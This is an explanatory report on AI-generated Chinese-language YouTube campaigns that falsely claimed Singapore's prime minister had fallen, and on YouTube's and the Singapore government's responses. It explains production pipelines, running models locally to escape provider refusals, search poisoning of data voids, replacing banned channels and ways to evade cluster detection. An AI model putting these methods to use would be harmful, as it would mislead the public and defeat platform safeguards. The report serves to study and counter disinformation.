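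The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake. The Online Citizen was summarising CNA's findings and cited no older video of its own. In the same sentence, it said the nearly 300 videos had surfaced "over several weeks", which would not fit a campaign more than a year old. Ang wrote of "the past few months", and MDDI said the accounts had published their videos "recently".

The videos surfaced in late 2025, but some may have been online earlier without anyone reporting them. CNA's summaries do not give the upload date of the oldest video in the sample, and the first channels may have disappeared before its staff began looking.

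## How such videos are made, placed in search results and paid for

Software can now do nearly all the work of making a video like those about Wong. A language model writes the script and a speech program reads it aloud. An editing program matches stock footage or an AI-made presenter to the narration and adds captions. The operator then uploads the video to one channel or many. Anthony Tung, the computer scientist whom *Zaobao* had interviewed, described much the same sequence on Singapore television in April, according to NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026). Ang of RSIS named two Chinese language models, DeepSeek and Ernie, as examples of the tools in use, but did not say how anyone had identified them.

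Tung later said in an interview that such tools run on an ordinary desktop computer, according to NUS School of Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?* Someone who runs them this way doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company can refuse their requests or cut off their access.

### From script to upload

The language model replaces a writer and, if the operator does not know the audience's language well, a translator. Careless operators leave signs that they used one. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 English- and Russian-language channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine with invented attacks. At least one channel still had a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. Repeated scripts, like those Ang's team found on the channels about Singapore,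 are another sign.

The synthetic voice-over that replaces a narrator tends to make mistakes that a person who knew the subject would notice. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) studied 20 YouTube channels that promoted the secession of Alberta, a province in western Canada. One voice read the word "cough" aloud, apparently from a stage direction, and another video called the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta prosperity project". Some of these channels paid human readers, so such mistakes do not prove that a voice was synthetic. In Mandarin, a more likely sign is the mispronunciation of a character with two readings, such as 行, which is *háng* in the word for "bank" and *xíng* in the word for "action".

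Such videos use stock clips and AI-made presenters instead of a camera crew. As a result, they can contain a software company's watermark or garbled lettering in the background, and the same footage can appear in dozens of videos. Automatic captions replace a transcriber. Software that converts simplified Chinese captions into traditional ones sometimes picks the wrong character. For example, the simplified character 后 can mean either "after" or "queen", which traditional script writes as 後 and 后. Such errors in the subtitles of the videos about Wong would suggest that the scripts were first written in simplified Chinese, but no published account mentions any.

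At the last step, one operator can run many channels that appear to have separate owners. DFRLab found videos on one channel that still carried another channel's branding, and eight channels that stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

Such traces can show that someone automated the work, and sometimes that channels share a supplier. They rarely identify the operator, because many people use the same models, voices and stock footage.

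### *The Infinite Slop Machine*

The best-documented comparison is *The Infinite Slop Machine*, published in May 2026 by the New Geopolitics Research Network, a Ukrainian network that calls itself independent and nonpartisan in *Who We Are?*. Its six authors work for Alliance4Europe, Internews Europe and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. MLex, a legal news service, described Alliance4Europe and Doublethink Lab as advocacy groups in *Coordinated YouTube network raises systemic risk concerns under EU law, report says* (2026). They do argue that YouTube is probably in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act, but their data on the channels are useful whether or not they are right about the law.

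The researchers identified at least 29 channels and analysed data on more than 7,300 videos from March to December 2025. They looked for channels with similar names, profile pictures, descriptions and posting schedules, then used software to collect details of the videos. They sorted the videos by title and checked the content of those still available.

Twenty of the channels were aimed mainly at Canadians and often criticized American tariffs. The others had names ending in "Hub" or "Updates" and dealt mostly with the Philippines. Some of their videos claimed that Philippine and Malaysian warships had clashed, which both navies denied. Most of the videos in both groups seem to have been made with InVideo, a commercial program that turns a written prompt into an edited video, and many still showed its logo.

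The evidence of a common operator is stronger for the "Hub" and "Updates" channels than for the Canadian ones. Five of the "Hub" and "Updates" channels opened on 23 June 2025 and posted their first videos at almost the same time two days later. For the Canadian channels, the strongest sign the researchers found was that all of them had opened in 2025, but so had a vast number of unrelated channels. Stories also moved quickly between the Canadian channels. On 5, 6 and 7 March 2026, three of them posted videos with nearly the same title about Toronto building surveillance aircraft for NATO, though copying could explain this.

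The number of videos is also a little uncertain. The researchers collected 4,953 "data points" on the "Hub" and "Updates" channels for August to December. If there were nine channels, each would have posted about 3.6 videos a day, but the researchers put the usual rate at two or three. Either the group had more channels or some videos were counted twice.

The researchers found no conclusive link to any state and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or influence. Nothing connects these channels to the ones about Wong, but their output shows how little work the videos in CNA's sample may have taken. At two uploads a day, a channel would need five days to match the average of just under ten videos per channel that CNA found.

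### What a video costs and what it earns

Ang, like Fawzi before him, puts the cost of a 20-minute video at US$1 to US$2. Neither showed the calculation, but the figure is plausible. A Mandarin narrator speaks perhaps 250 characters a minute, so the script would have about 5,000. A cheap language model can write that for a cent or two. At US$16 per million characters, a common list price for synthetic speech in recent years, the narration costs another 8 cents. Editing software and footage would account for most of the rest, not counting the operator's time.

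At Ang's price, the nearly 300 videos that CNA analysed would have cost about US$300 to US$600, or less if several channels posted the same file. Human presenters are also cheap, but they cost more. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) exposed an American business whose actors read political scripts to the camera. A casting notice offered US$26 a script, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. At that rate, 300 videos would cost US$7,800 in actors' fees alone.

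Income is harder to estimate because YouTube does not publish what it pays for each language or topic. Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics, has for years based its public estimates on US$0.25 to US$4 per thousand views. A study by the video-editing company Kapwing allows a rough check. It found 278 popular channels that posted only low-quality AI videos, with more than 63 billion views in total and estimated earnings of US$117 million a year, according to The Standard's *Over 21 percent videos shown to new YouTube users are AI slop*. Dividing the earnings by the views gives about US$1.86 per thousand views. Kapwing's estimate probably implies a higher rate, because the views are lifetime totals and the earnings are for a single year.

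The number of views that repays a video is its cost, divided by the income per thousand views and multiplied by 1,000.

| Income per thousand views | Views to repay a US$1 video | Views to repay a US$2 video | Views to repay 300 videos at US$2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$0.25 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2.4 million |
| US$1.86 | about 540 | about 1,080 | about 323,000 |
| US$4.00 | 250 | 500 | 150,000 |

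Political videos of this type often do better than that. The Guardian's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025) reported on more than 150 anonymous channels that attacked Britain's governing party. They had made over 56,000 videos, which averaged about 21,000 views each in 2025. Even at the lowest rate, that would bring in around US$5 per video. Hardly anyone watched many of the videos, but an operator who pays a dollar or two for each can afford a lot of failures.

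CNA reported millions of views for the videos about Singapore. Two million views would be worth US$500 at the lowest rate and US$8,000 at the highest, if the viewers were people rather than bots and every channel qualified for payment.

### YouTube's conditions for earning

Most new channels do not qualify for a share of YouTube's advertising income. In 2025, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past twelve months or ten million views of short videos in 90 days. If the average viewer watches four minutes of a 20-minute video, the channel needs 60,000 views to reach 4,000 hours, and its owner earns nothing from those views.

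Two million views spread evenly over the 30 channels in CNA's sample would be about 67,000 each, barely enough to qualify for payment. More likely, a few channels had most of the views, and only those could have earned money.

YouTube runs advertisements even on channels outside its partner programme and keeps the income from those, so advertisements on a video do not prove that its maker is paid. DFRLab saw advertisements on the war videos but could not determine whether any of the channels belonged to the programme.

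Channels that do belong must follow content rules. On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and specified that it included mass-produced videos. It called the change minor because such videos had never been eligible. The rule excludes videos that seem to come from one template with little variation, or that are easy to replicate at scale, such as AI-generated content made with generic templates and without the creator's own insights. YouTube applies the rule to whole channels, so a channel can lose all its income over some offending videos. Reviewers cannot watch every video, so they may focus on the newest and most viewed ones, along with titles and descriptions.

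This rule may not exclude a channel about Wong's downfall, since it depends on whether the substance of the channel's videos varies. A channel with one video on Lee's plot, another on Hainan's port and a third on departing companies might pass, although all three stories are false. YouTube's separate rule on reused content seems a better fit, because it excludes material that other creators have uploaded many times. But a reviewer who checks one channel at a time may not notice that nine others have the same script.

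YouTube rewrote its guidance again in July 2026. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported that the guidance now singles out AI personas who discuss sensitive subjects such as health and finance. Tubefilter (2026) noted that the underlying rules had not changed. It also reported that the guidance excludes misleading narratives. The guidance's example, realistic images that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died, is similar to an invented resignation.

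A channel that loses its income under these rules can stay online. The loss matters little to an operator who has a political purpose or is gathering an audience for a later fraud, a motive Ang considered possible. Operators can also adapt, and Ross and colleagues suspect that some of the Alberta channels brought in human narrators because of the 2025 change.

### How search poisoning works

Keywords and hashtags help a video most in YouTube's search. When a viewer searches, YouTube compares the words they type with titles, descriptions and the videos themselves, and also takes into account how other viewers have responded. Its recommendations depend mainly on what the viewer, and people with similar habits, have watched before.

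Suppose someone in Singapore hears from a relative that Wong is finished and searches YouTube for 黄循财 下台, his Chinese name followed by a word for stepping down. He has not stepped down, so no newsroom has made a video reporting that he has. The genuine Chinese-language videos about him show speeches, interviews and foreign visits, and match only his name. If 30 channels each upload one video with both terms in the title, and add hashtags for Singapore and Wong, all 30 match the whole query. They could fill all the results the viewer scrolls through, at a total cost of US$30 to US$60.

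YouTube ranks videos on more than matching words, so the real results would be more mixed. But the same 30 videos would be hard to find among the results for "Trump tariffs" in English, because newsrooms around the world publish on that subject every day. Researchers call a search query a data void when there is little reliable material to answer it. A search for a rumour about a small country's leader, in a language that only some of its newsrooms use, is likely to be one.

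YouTube told the Guardian that its systems feature authoritative news prominently in search results, but they can do so only if such news exists. Denials usually come after the false story, and an English-language denial does not contain the words of a Chinese query. Ang worried that someone who gets the news from exciting Mandarin videos may never see an official rebuttal in English. AI chatbots that search the web have a similar weakness. In The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, singled out niche topics when discussing how chatbots' recommendations are manipulated.

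CNA's article in the South China Morning Post describes the hashtags about Singapore and Wong as a way of "contaminating" Chinese-language results and drawing in people who might not otherwise watch such videos. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show how well the hashtags worked. Measuring that would require running the same searches from new accounts over several days and counting how many of the top results came from these channels. None of the reports on CNA's investigation gives such a count.

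The simultaneous uploads that CNA found may also have helped the videos rank on YouTube. According to TNW, Caleb Chan, the entrepreneur to whom Semafor traced the American network of hired actors, wrote that YouTube's ranking system treats a hashtag as breaking news when many accounts publish it within minutes. Chan said he had tested this nine times, but nobody has audited the claim, and his company sells a service that creates such accounts quickly.

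After a viewer finds and watches one video about Wong's fall through search, YouTube may recommend more. It also recommends AI-made videos to people who have not looked for them. Kapwing found that low-quality AI videos made up more than 21% of those that YouTube showed to new users. That figure covers every subject, so it does not show how often YouTube recommended the videos about Wong.

### Replacing deleted channels

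When YouTube deletes a channel, the operator still has the scripts and finished files and can open another account for free. Even if YouTube recognises and blocks the old files, the operator can make ten new videos for US$10 to US$20. CNA found that channels about Singapore were quickly replaced, and DFRLab saw the same with the war channels. Some became unavailable during DFRLab's research while others with identical features emerged, and 23 of the 26 it had analysed were still active when it published.

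When a channel is deleted, its operator loses the subscribers and the hours of viewing that counted towards payment. This hurts someone who lives on advertising more than someone who only wants the videos seen. Operators can avoid part of the loss by using old accounts. Ross and colleagues noticed channels that wiped their videos and switched to other subjects, such as true crime. They explain that buying an established account can work better than opening one, because platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness by its age. The oldest of DFRLab's war channels dated from 2007.

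Removing accounts one at a time can therefore go on for months. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* reported that the California governor's office had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube removed. Many had carried AI-generated material about the governor and the state's supposed decline. YouTube removed several more channels after the article was published, according to TNW.

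A replacement channel is easier to catch if YouTube compares it with channels it already knows. Ross and colleagues made such a comparison by searching YouTube for the video titles of one known channel, which turned up more than 1,000 channels. They then measured the Levenshtein distance between titles, which is the number of characters one must add, delete or change to turn one into the other. Thirty-five channels had titles nearly identical to those of the first. The researchers checked these by hand and kept the 20 that were both inauthentic and focused on Alberta.

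This method finds copies but misses paraphrases such as "Wong has fallen from power" and "Singapore's leader is out", which share few letters. The researchers therefore also transcribed 4,474 videos and extracted about 300,000 claims from them. A language model turned each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings got similar numbers. A second program grouped claims with similar numbers, which revealed the ones that several channels had repeated. With a model trained on several languages, the same method could match a Mandarin script to its English version.

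Posting times provide a separate test of whether channels are connected. Suppose that two unconnected channels each post two videos a day at random times. The chance that a given upload falls within a minute of one of the other channel's is about 0.3% (4 of the day's 1,440 minutes). A month of 60 uploads would produce about 0.17 such coincidences on average, so ten would be very hard to attribute to chance. However, many owners schedule uploads on the hour or in the evening, and an investigator would have to allow for that.

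Neither test is reliable by itself. Dozens of genuine newsrooms publish the same agency story within minutes of each other, so their reports match in both timing and meaning. Investigators also need signs of a hidden connection, such as the matching creation times that CNA found.

*The slop purge has arrived* describes a research paper on a YouTube system that removes whole clusters of channels based on upload timing, shared scripts, similar titles and relationships between accounts. In six months, the system terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters, an average of fewer than three per cluster. The article warns that the system could confuse podcast networks and children's media companies with these clusters, because they also use templates and synchronised schedules.

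Operators can try to evade such a system by rewording scripts and spreading out their uploads. Rewording takes almost no effort, but spreading out the uploads would lose them any advantage they gain from posting videos with the same hashtag all at once.

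## YouTube's removals and the government's decision not to order corrections, February and March 2026

By the time CNA published its report on 25 February 2026, YouTube had already closed some of the channels. Malay Mail reported that a spokesperson told CNA that YouTube does not allow "spam, scams, or other deceptive practices" and had terminated "the flagged channels" under those policies. The Online Citizen wrote that Google, YouTube's owner, terminated several accounts within 12 hours of hearing about them. Neither outlet identified who had flagged the channels, but it was probably CNA, since YouTube gave its statement to CNA.

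YouTube took only twelve hours to act, but that was after someone else had found the channels. The videos had been spreading since late 2025. YouTube had responded similarly to Shadow Play in 2023, and in 2025 it suspended most of the AI-made political channels aimed at Canada while DFRLab was still investigating them. The automated system for removing whole clusters of channels needs no tip-off, but Outlook Respawn reported that Google had not confirmed that YouTube was the platform using it.

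It is also unclear how many channels YouTube removed. "The flagged channels" could mean all of the 30 or more in CNA's sample or only a handful. Replacements appeared soon afterwards.

### What YouTube's rules forbid

The spokesperson's statement closely follows YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*. The policies prohibit posting the same content repeatedly across one or more channels, uploading masses of material copied from other creators, and using software to post videos without regard for quality. The channels that CNA found using identical scripts seem to have broken the rule on repeated content.

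A moderator can apply that rule quickly and without knowing anything about Singapore's politics, because it covers copied videos whether or not their stories are true. But it may not cover false stories that an operator posts only once each, and a channel may break it by repeatedly reposting accurate news.

The same policy prohibits misleading titles, but its examples mostly concern titles that don't match the video, such as one announcing a recent news event that the video doesn't cover. A video titled "fallen from power" whose narrator spends 20 minutes describing Wong's fall would pass that test, although Wong was still in office. The policy also more broadly bans tricking users into believing that content is something it is not, and a moderator could perhaps apply that ban to fiction presented as news.

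YouTube can respond to a violation by cutting off a channel's advertising income, removing a video or terminating the channel. In December 2025 it terminated two channels that made fake AI film trailers. It had earlier suspended both from its partner programme and readmitted them after they made corrections, but a spokesperson said they then returned to "clear violations" of the spam and metadata policies, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*. YouTube does not seem to have given the channels about Singapore a similar chance to make corrections.

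A rule against falsehood would require YouTube to decide what is true. YouTube has some rules of this kind, but they cover only particular harms, such as false instructions on how to vote, rather than every invented story about a politician. It has also retreated from some of these rules, as The Standard's *YouTube to reinstate creators banned over misinformation* reported in September 2025.

YouTube also requires creators to label realistic content made or altered with AI. Google (2024) wrote in its announcement of the labels that YouTube might add one itself where content could mislead people, and that it would consider penalties for creators who persistently failed to disclose. The deepfake of Charlie Munger would need a label, but a script written by a language model would not, because YouTube exempted scripts when it introduced the requirement. A labelled video could still claim that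 Wong had resigned, since the label covers how the pictures or sound were made, not whether the story is true.

### The ministry's answer of 5 March

Besides rejecting the videos' claims as fabricated, MDDI said that the public's own discernment was the most important protection.

On 2 March, MDDI (2026) answered a question about AI-made campaigns in general from another member of parliament, Choo Pei Ling. It said that POFMA allowed the government to correct AI-generated falsehoods and counteract coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It also mentioned FICA, the election law and the Broadcasting Act, under which the media regulator can have "egregious" content disabled for users in Singapore. Three days later, the ministry explained to Fawzi why it had issued no correction directions over the videos about Wong. Fawzi had asked for an oral answer but received a written one, so he could not ask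 the minister a follow-up question in the chamber.

MDDI argued that Singaporeans and residents would clearly see that the storylines were made up. Tung, the computer scientist whom *Zaobao* interviewed, had similarly said that most citizens were educated enough to judge sensational claims, according to NUS Computing. Neither offered evidence about people who had watched the videos. POFMA can apply to a false statement even if nobody believes it, but a minister may reasonably decide that correcting an absurd one would not serve the public interest. When parliament debated the law, however, the government argued that falsehoods with no immediate visible effect could be just as dangerous as dramatic ones. In *Second Reading Speech by Senior Minister of State for Law*, Tong (2019) warned of "slow drip" falsehoods that could damage a diverse society over time.

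MDDI also noted that *Zaobao* and CNA had reported the government's statement, so readers could find a denial in Chinese and in English. But the people who watched the videos do not necessarily follow these outlets. Tong made this point in 2019, citing a study of a false rumour about Emmanuel Macron that found almost no overlap on Twitter between the people who saw the rumour and those who saw its correction.

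The ministry's remaining reason was that YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts "that we were aware of". The ministry did not say how many. It acknowledged that similar videos and accounts had resurfaced, which it called typical of disinformation campaigns.

According to MDDI, YouTube had removed the videos under its guidelines against "misinformation and spam", but YouTube did not mention misinformation in its statement to CNA. The ministry may have known of other removals or used the word loosely. The available evidence suggests that YouTube judged the channels to be deceptive spam, without finding that their stories about Wong were false.

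Fawzi had also asked whether the government would investigate the source of the videos. MDDI replied that it would work with platforms to "review and investigate these videos". It did not say whether it suspected a foreign operator, and it has published no findings.

### The Online Citizen's objection

The Online Citizen argued that this was exactly the kind of campaign ministers had said they needed POFMA for. It recalled that in 2019 K. Shanmugam, then law minister as well as home affairs minister, had described bots, trolls, fake accounts and foreign states as the core threat. It wrote that in practice the government had used the law overwhelmingly against politicians, independent media and activists.

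The documents from 2019 support much of this account. The Ministry of Law's *New Bill to Protect Society from Online Falsehoods and Malicious Actors* (2019) presented the bill as protection from falsehoods "created by malicious actors". Tong listed disrupting fake accounts among the bill's purposes. He also said a large majority of the law's tools were for platforms rather than individual publishers. The Online Citizen's paraphrase added "coordinated bad actors" alongside platforms, but Tong did not say this in that passage.

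But the law was never aimed only at bots. Rahmat Lim's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill introduced in Singapore Parliament* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists four aims. The first is to prevent false statements in general and counteract their effects, and the third concerns coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam* (2019), Shanmugam told parliament that the bill was "not a silver bullet".

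The Online Citizen's count of 89 cases and 143 correction directions is almost certainly right for early March. POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026) gives 92 cases and 146 correction directions. POFMA Office's *Media Centre* shows that ministers ordered corrections on 17, 23 and 26 March, which accounts for the difference of three. The totals had not changed by 1 July.

These tables do not classify cases by who received an order, so they cannot be used to confirm the claim that most cases concerned politicians, independent media and activists. They show that 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 were about COVID-19, but those cases could also have involved politicians or activists. Checking the claim would require reviewing the cases one by one.

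Two other figures support the objection more directly. Of the 190 correction orders of all kinds up to March, 146 (77%) went to people or organisations that had made a statement, and the other 44 went to platforms, newspapers or broadcasters. POFMA also has an order specifically for bots and coordinated inauthentic accounts, the account restriction direction, but no minister had used it by 1 July, according to POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026).

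The Online Citizen has a direct stake in this argument. According to MDDI (2026), the site and its affiliated pages received 25 correction directions in six years, about one in six of all those issued. When The Online Citizen published its objection, its website and several of its social media pages were "declared online locations", a status for repeat publishers of falsehoods. They had to carry a warning to readers, and their operator could not profit from them (MDDI, *Operators of The Online Citizen (TOC)'s Online Platforms Prohibited*, 2025).

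On 23 March Tong, by then law minister, issued a correction direction to The Online Citizen's chief editor, Terry Xu, and its Taiwanese publisher, Miao Yi Infotech, over an article on the attorney-general's reappointment, Mothership (2026) reported. They had to print the correction in *The Straits Times* as well as online. We, The Citizens' *WTC Wrap* (2026), a newsletter critical of the government, called this an escalation. In June the government accused the operator of using an alternate website to get round the restrictions and extended them to that site, according to MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website* (2026).

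This history is a good reason to check what The Online Citizen writes about POFMA, but the figures it gave match the official ones.

### The government's defence of the law

Ministers have always denied that POFMA is a political weapon. Shanmugam did so in the May 2019 debate on the bill (Tham, 2019). Parliament then passed it by 72 votes to nine, with all nine votes against coming from the Workers' Party. In *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill*, Lim (2019) accepted on the party's behalf that bots and foreign interference were real concerns. It was therefore not odd for Fawzi, a Workers' Party member, to ask in 2026 why the government had not used the law against what looked like bots.

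Shanmugam's main defence was that the government already had wider powers. Under the Broadcasting Act it could order the removal of material that was true or only opinion, and the courts had less say than under POFMA. Tong added that readers can compare a correction with the original post and decide for themselves.

The government also points to its record in court. In their *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026), MDDI and MinLaw counted 24 directions against The Online Citizen up to 23 March. The site had unsuccessfully challenged three and had not disputed 20 others. The Online Citizen does not accept that leaving a direction unchallenged means agreeing with it. In *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), it wrote that it was complying with a further direction of 26 March because the law required it to, and that its article had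 drawn inferences from public information.

The court record is good evidence that the challenged statements met the law's definition of a falsehood, but much weaker evidence that ministers choose their targets impartially. Ministers decide which false statements warrant an order, and nobody can appeal to the High Court when a minister decides not to issue one. But politicians and news sites make a large share of public claims about the government, so even an impartial official would probably send them many of the orders.

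### What an order could have achieved

Whether MDDI was right not to use POFMA depends partly on how effective POFMA orders could have been against channels that appear and disappear within weeks.

| Order | What it requires | Number issued by 1 July 2026 | Likely effect on the videos about Wong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who posted the falsehood displays a notice | 146 | Small, because an anonymous operator can ignore it or abandon the channel |
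| Targeted correction direction | The platform shows a notice to users who saw the falsehood | 39 | Could inform viewers in Singapore, including past ones whom YouTube can identify |
| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers or broadcasters carry a notice to all their users in Singapore | 5 | Would not depend on any channel staying online, but would repeat the rumour to people who had never heard it |
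| Disabling direction | The platform blocks the falsehood in Singapore and, if ordered, identical copies | 0 | Small once YouTube has removed a video, and a reworded script is not an identical copy |
| Account restriction direction | The platform stops inauthentic accounts or bots from communicating in Singapore | 0 | Small once YouTube has terminated a channel, and the operator can open another |

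The government can issue an order to a channel that does not give its owner's real name. In February 2025 it issued one to a YouTube account called Twenty Two Thirty over a video about a house at 26 Ridout Road, according to CNA's *POFMA orders for The Online Citizen, Twenty Two Thirty YouTube channel*. But an operator who is hidden and probably abroad has little reason to comply.

The government can follow up a correction order to a website by blocking the site. In January 2025 it ordered a correction to an article about Wong, "Singapore's new prime minister entangled in old politics", on the East Asia Forum, an academic site based in Australia. The site did not comply, and MDDI had it blocked two days later (MDDI, 2025). In November MDDI did the same to the news site MalaysiaNow, again after two days (MDDI, 2025). The government took neither step over the hundreds of anonymous YouTube videos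 about Wong. The contrast looks bad for the government, though blocking a small website is much easier than blocking one operator on YouTube, which internet providers could do only by blocking YouTube for everyone.

The government could instead have ordered the platform to show corrections. In September 2025 an American comedian, Sammy Obeid, ignored a correction direction over his posts about two cancelled shows. Three days after that direction, the government ordered Meta and X to show the correction to every user in Singapore who had seen the posts or would see them (Devaraj, 2025, *Pofma order issued to Meta, X over US comedian's posts*). It has also issued such orders over reposts. In October 2024, after several people reposted statements about executions that a group known as TJC had already been required to correct, the government ordered Meta to alert users who had seen the new posts,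 Marketing-Interactive reported.

Under an order of this kind, viewers in Singapore could have received a notice in Mandarin that Wong had not resigned. When YouTube deletes a video, people who have already watched it don't learn that it was false, and some may even take its disappearance as proof that someone wanted to hide the truth.

A correction order would have had limits. YouTube can identify only some viewers, such as those who were signed in. A minister must also point to a false statement of fact, and titles such as "The chaos in Singapore" hardly contain one. Officials would have to find the videos first, and each new story might need another order. If few people in Singapore had watched the videos, the orders would have achieved very little, but MDDI published no estimate of the local audience.

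A general correction would have avoided the need to pursue channels one by one. Tong had called it "especially appropriate" when a campaign of falsehoods was under way, because a warning could prepare people before the falsehoods reached them. That fits the situation in February 2026. Yet an official notice on every platform that the prime minister had not fallen from power would have given the rumour more publicity than the videos could. CNA and *Zaobao* were already reporting that the stories were false, so the government had a fair case for not ordering a correction.

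MDDI was therefore right that correction directions to the channels themselves would have been nearly useless. Its argument based on YouTube's removals is less convincing, because the removals didn't inform people who had already watched the videos or stop the videos from returning. That argument is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's reasoning about The Online Citizen in the same month. MDDI wanted a printed correction in that case because falsehoods can spread by word of mouth to people who never saw the original, and the same is true of gossip about a prime minister's resignation.

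The Online Citizen did not say which order would have worked. An account restriction direction would have officially identified the campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and might have put a list of the accounts on the public record, as the FICA order against Guo's network did. But in practice it would have added little to the terminations YouTube had already carried out worldwide.

The government did block other material later in the year, including six inauthentic news sites in April, according to Mothership (2026), and 14 posts about the Indian community by early June, according to ThreatCluster's *PM Wong Addresses AI-Enabled Disinformation Threats in Singapore* (2026). The total number of blocking orders under POFMA did not change between March and July, so the government must have used other laws.

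### Falsehoods in Mandarin, corrections in English

Benjamin Ang, the security researcher whose team examined the channels, argues in an article for RSIS that the response has a deeper weakness, because platforms and researchers watch English-language content closely but neglect Singapore's other official languages. Automated filters miss slang and cultural references in those languages. Most experts work mainly in English, so they overlook the early signs of a hostile information campaign in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil.

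The gap remains after someone spots a false video. Even if an English rebuttal reaches the viewers of a Mandarin video, the video's makers can present the rebuttal as an English-speaking elite's attempt to suppress a truth that only Mandarin speakers are brave enough to hear. Ang fears that over time Singaporeans who rely on different languages could come to believe very different versions of events.

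He proposes more monitoring and fact-checking in several languages, by people who understand how a story will sound to a particular community. Multilingual language models developed in Asia could flag sensational material before it spreads widely. He also wants community figures trusted by speakers of each language to debunk false stories on services where they circulate, such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Telegram. These figures could explain the tactics behind such videos in advance, so that viewers recognise them.

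Ang is more persuasive about the rebuttals than about the monitoring. Moderation in English is also weak, as Shadow Play and the anonymous channels attacking Britain's government showed. Ang does not compare how fast YouTube removes Mandarin and English videos, and the company he names as having weak filters is Meta. The Chinese-language newspaper *Zaobao* reported the story before CNA did. Malay and Tamil speakers might be worse served in a similar case, because fewer newsrooms work in those languages.

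People who get their news from YouTube and relatives' messages could easily have missed *Zaobao*'s article. Ang's community figures might reach them, but would be much less useful if viewers came to think the government had recruited them. A targeted correction in Mandarin would have appeared on the platform where people had watched the video. Ang does not discuss this option. He overlooks POFMA when he writes that the content was "not explicitly illegal, and therefore not subject to regulation". As Tong explained in 2019, a person can receive a direction under the law without having done anything illegal.

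In a speech during the annual budget debate, Henry Kwek called for funding for public-media newsrooms, describing public service media as the country's "truth infrastructure" and "trust infrastructure". He argued that secure funding would help media professionals see a future in the industry. Marketing-Interactive's report on the speech connected it to the videos about Wong but did not quote Kwek mentioning them.

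The case gives Kwek's proposal some support, since *Zaobao* and CNA did most to expose the videos. But they did so with their existing funding, and Marketing-Interactive didn't report how much more Kwek thought was needed. Extra funding could pay for a larger verification team that works in Mandarin, Malay and Tamil and posts its findings as short videos on YouTube. It would do less for viewers who already distrust the government, because they may not believe a state-funded broadcaster that says the prime minister's job is safe.

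## Further campaigns and the first blocking orders against them, April to November 2026

Despite YouTube's removals in February and March, five more batches of false videos about Singapore came to light between May and November 2026, on YouTube, TikTok and other platforms. In June the police ordered three technology companies to block 14 posts about the country's Indian community, although in March the government had issued no correction directions over the videos about Wong.

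Nearly all the figures come from CNA. Its studies measured different things, so adding up their totals would mean little.

| Reported in 2026 | Platform | What CNA counted | Views | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | YouTube | Nearly 300 videos, seven in ten of which attacked Wong | Millions | Synthetic voice-overs and some deepfakes |
| 13 July | TikTok | Over 550 videos from at least 30 accounts, nearly nine in ten false or misleading | Over 3 million | AI-made or altered women in almost every video |
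| 28 July | YouTube | Some 260 videos of a fake Jack Ma | Over 1 million | Deepfakes |
| 29 October | Several | Close to 400 posts about Singapore and Indonesia | Nearly 12 million | Unclear |
| 30 November | YouTube | 370 videos by CTi News, 186 with a false, misleading or unproven claim | – | Human presenters |

No published evidence shows that whoever ran the channels about Wong also ran any of the later batches. The known similarities are loose. The stories overlap, the makers used the same kinds of software, and different accounts repeat the same scripts.

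### Clips that called Singapore ungrateful

In May, at least 40 clips with identical scripts called Singapore ungrateful to China. As with the videos about Wong, the repetition does not prove that one operator was behind the clips.

The accusation resembles the February story that Singapore was an American pawn, since both portray Singapore as profiting from China while siding with Washington. Singapore has been one of China's largest foreign investors for years, so China has benefited too. But calling Singapore "ungrateful" is an opinion, and a minister could not have used POFMA against it unless the script also contained a false statement of fact.

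### The June order on posts about the Indian community

On 6 June Edwin Tong, the law minister and second minister for home affairs, told reporters that the police had issued directions under OCHA to Google, Meta and X. The companies had to take all reasonable steps to disable access to the material in Singapore. People in other countries could still see it.

MHA's *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong* (2026), the home affairs ministry's transcript of his remarks, includes his summary of the Chinese-language videos. They made five claims:

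- Ethnic Chinese have a greater right to belong in Singapore than other groups.
- The country's multiracial policy is a façade meant to appeal to Western values.
- Singapore is stable because most of its people are Chinese, and multiracialism has nothing to do with it.
- Ethnic Indian politicians, whose numbers are growing, would favour Indian immigrants.
- Singapore's culture is fundamentally Chinese, and the country will suffer if the government distances itself from China while neglecting the "threat" of a growing Indian community.

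The 14 posts also suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore, according to *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026). As evidence, they showed crowded streets in Little India and Indian devotees at a religious festival in Pagoda Street. Pagoda Street is in Chinatown, but it runs beside the Sri Mariamman Temple, which Hindus founded in 1827. A viewer abroad who didn't know this might take the festival scene for a recent takeover.

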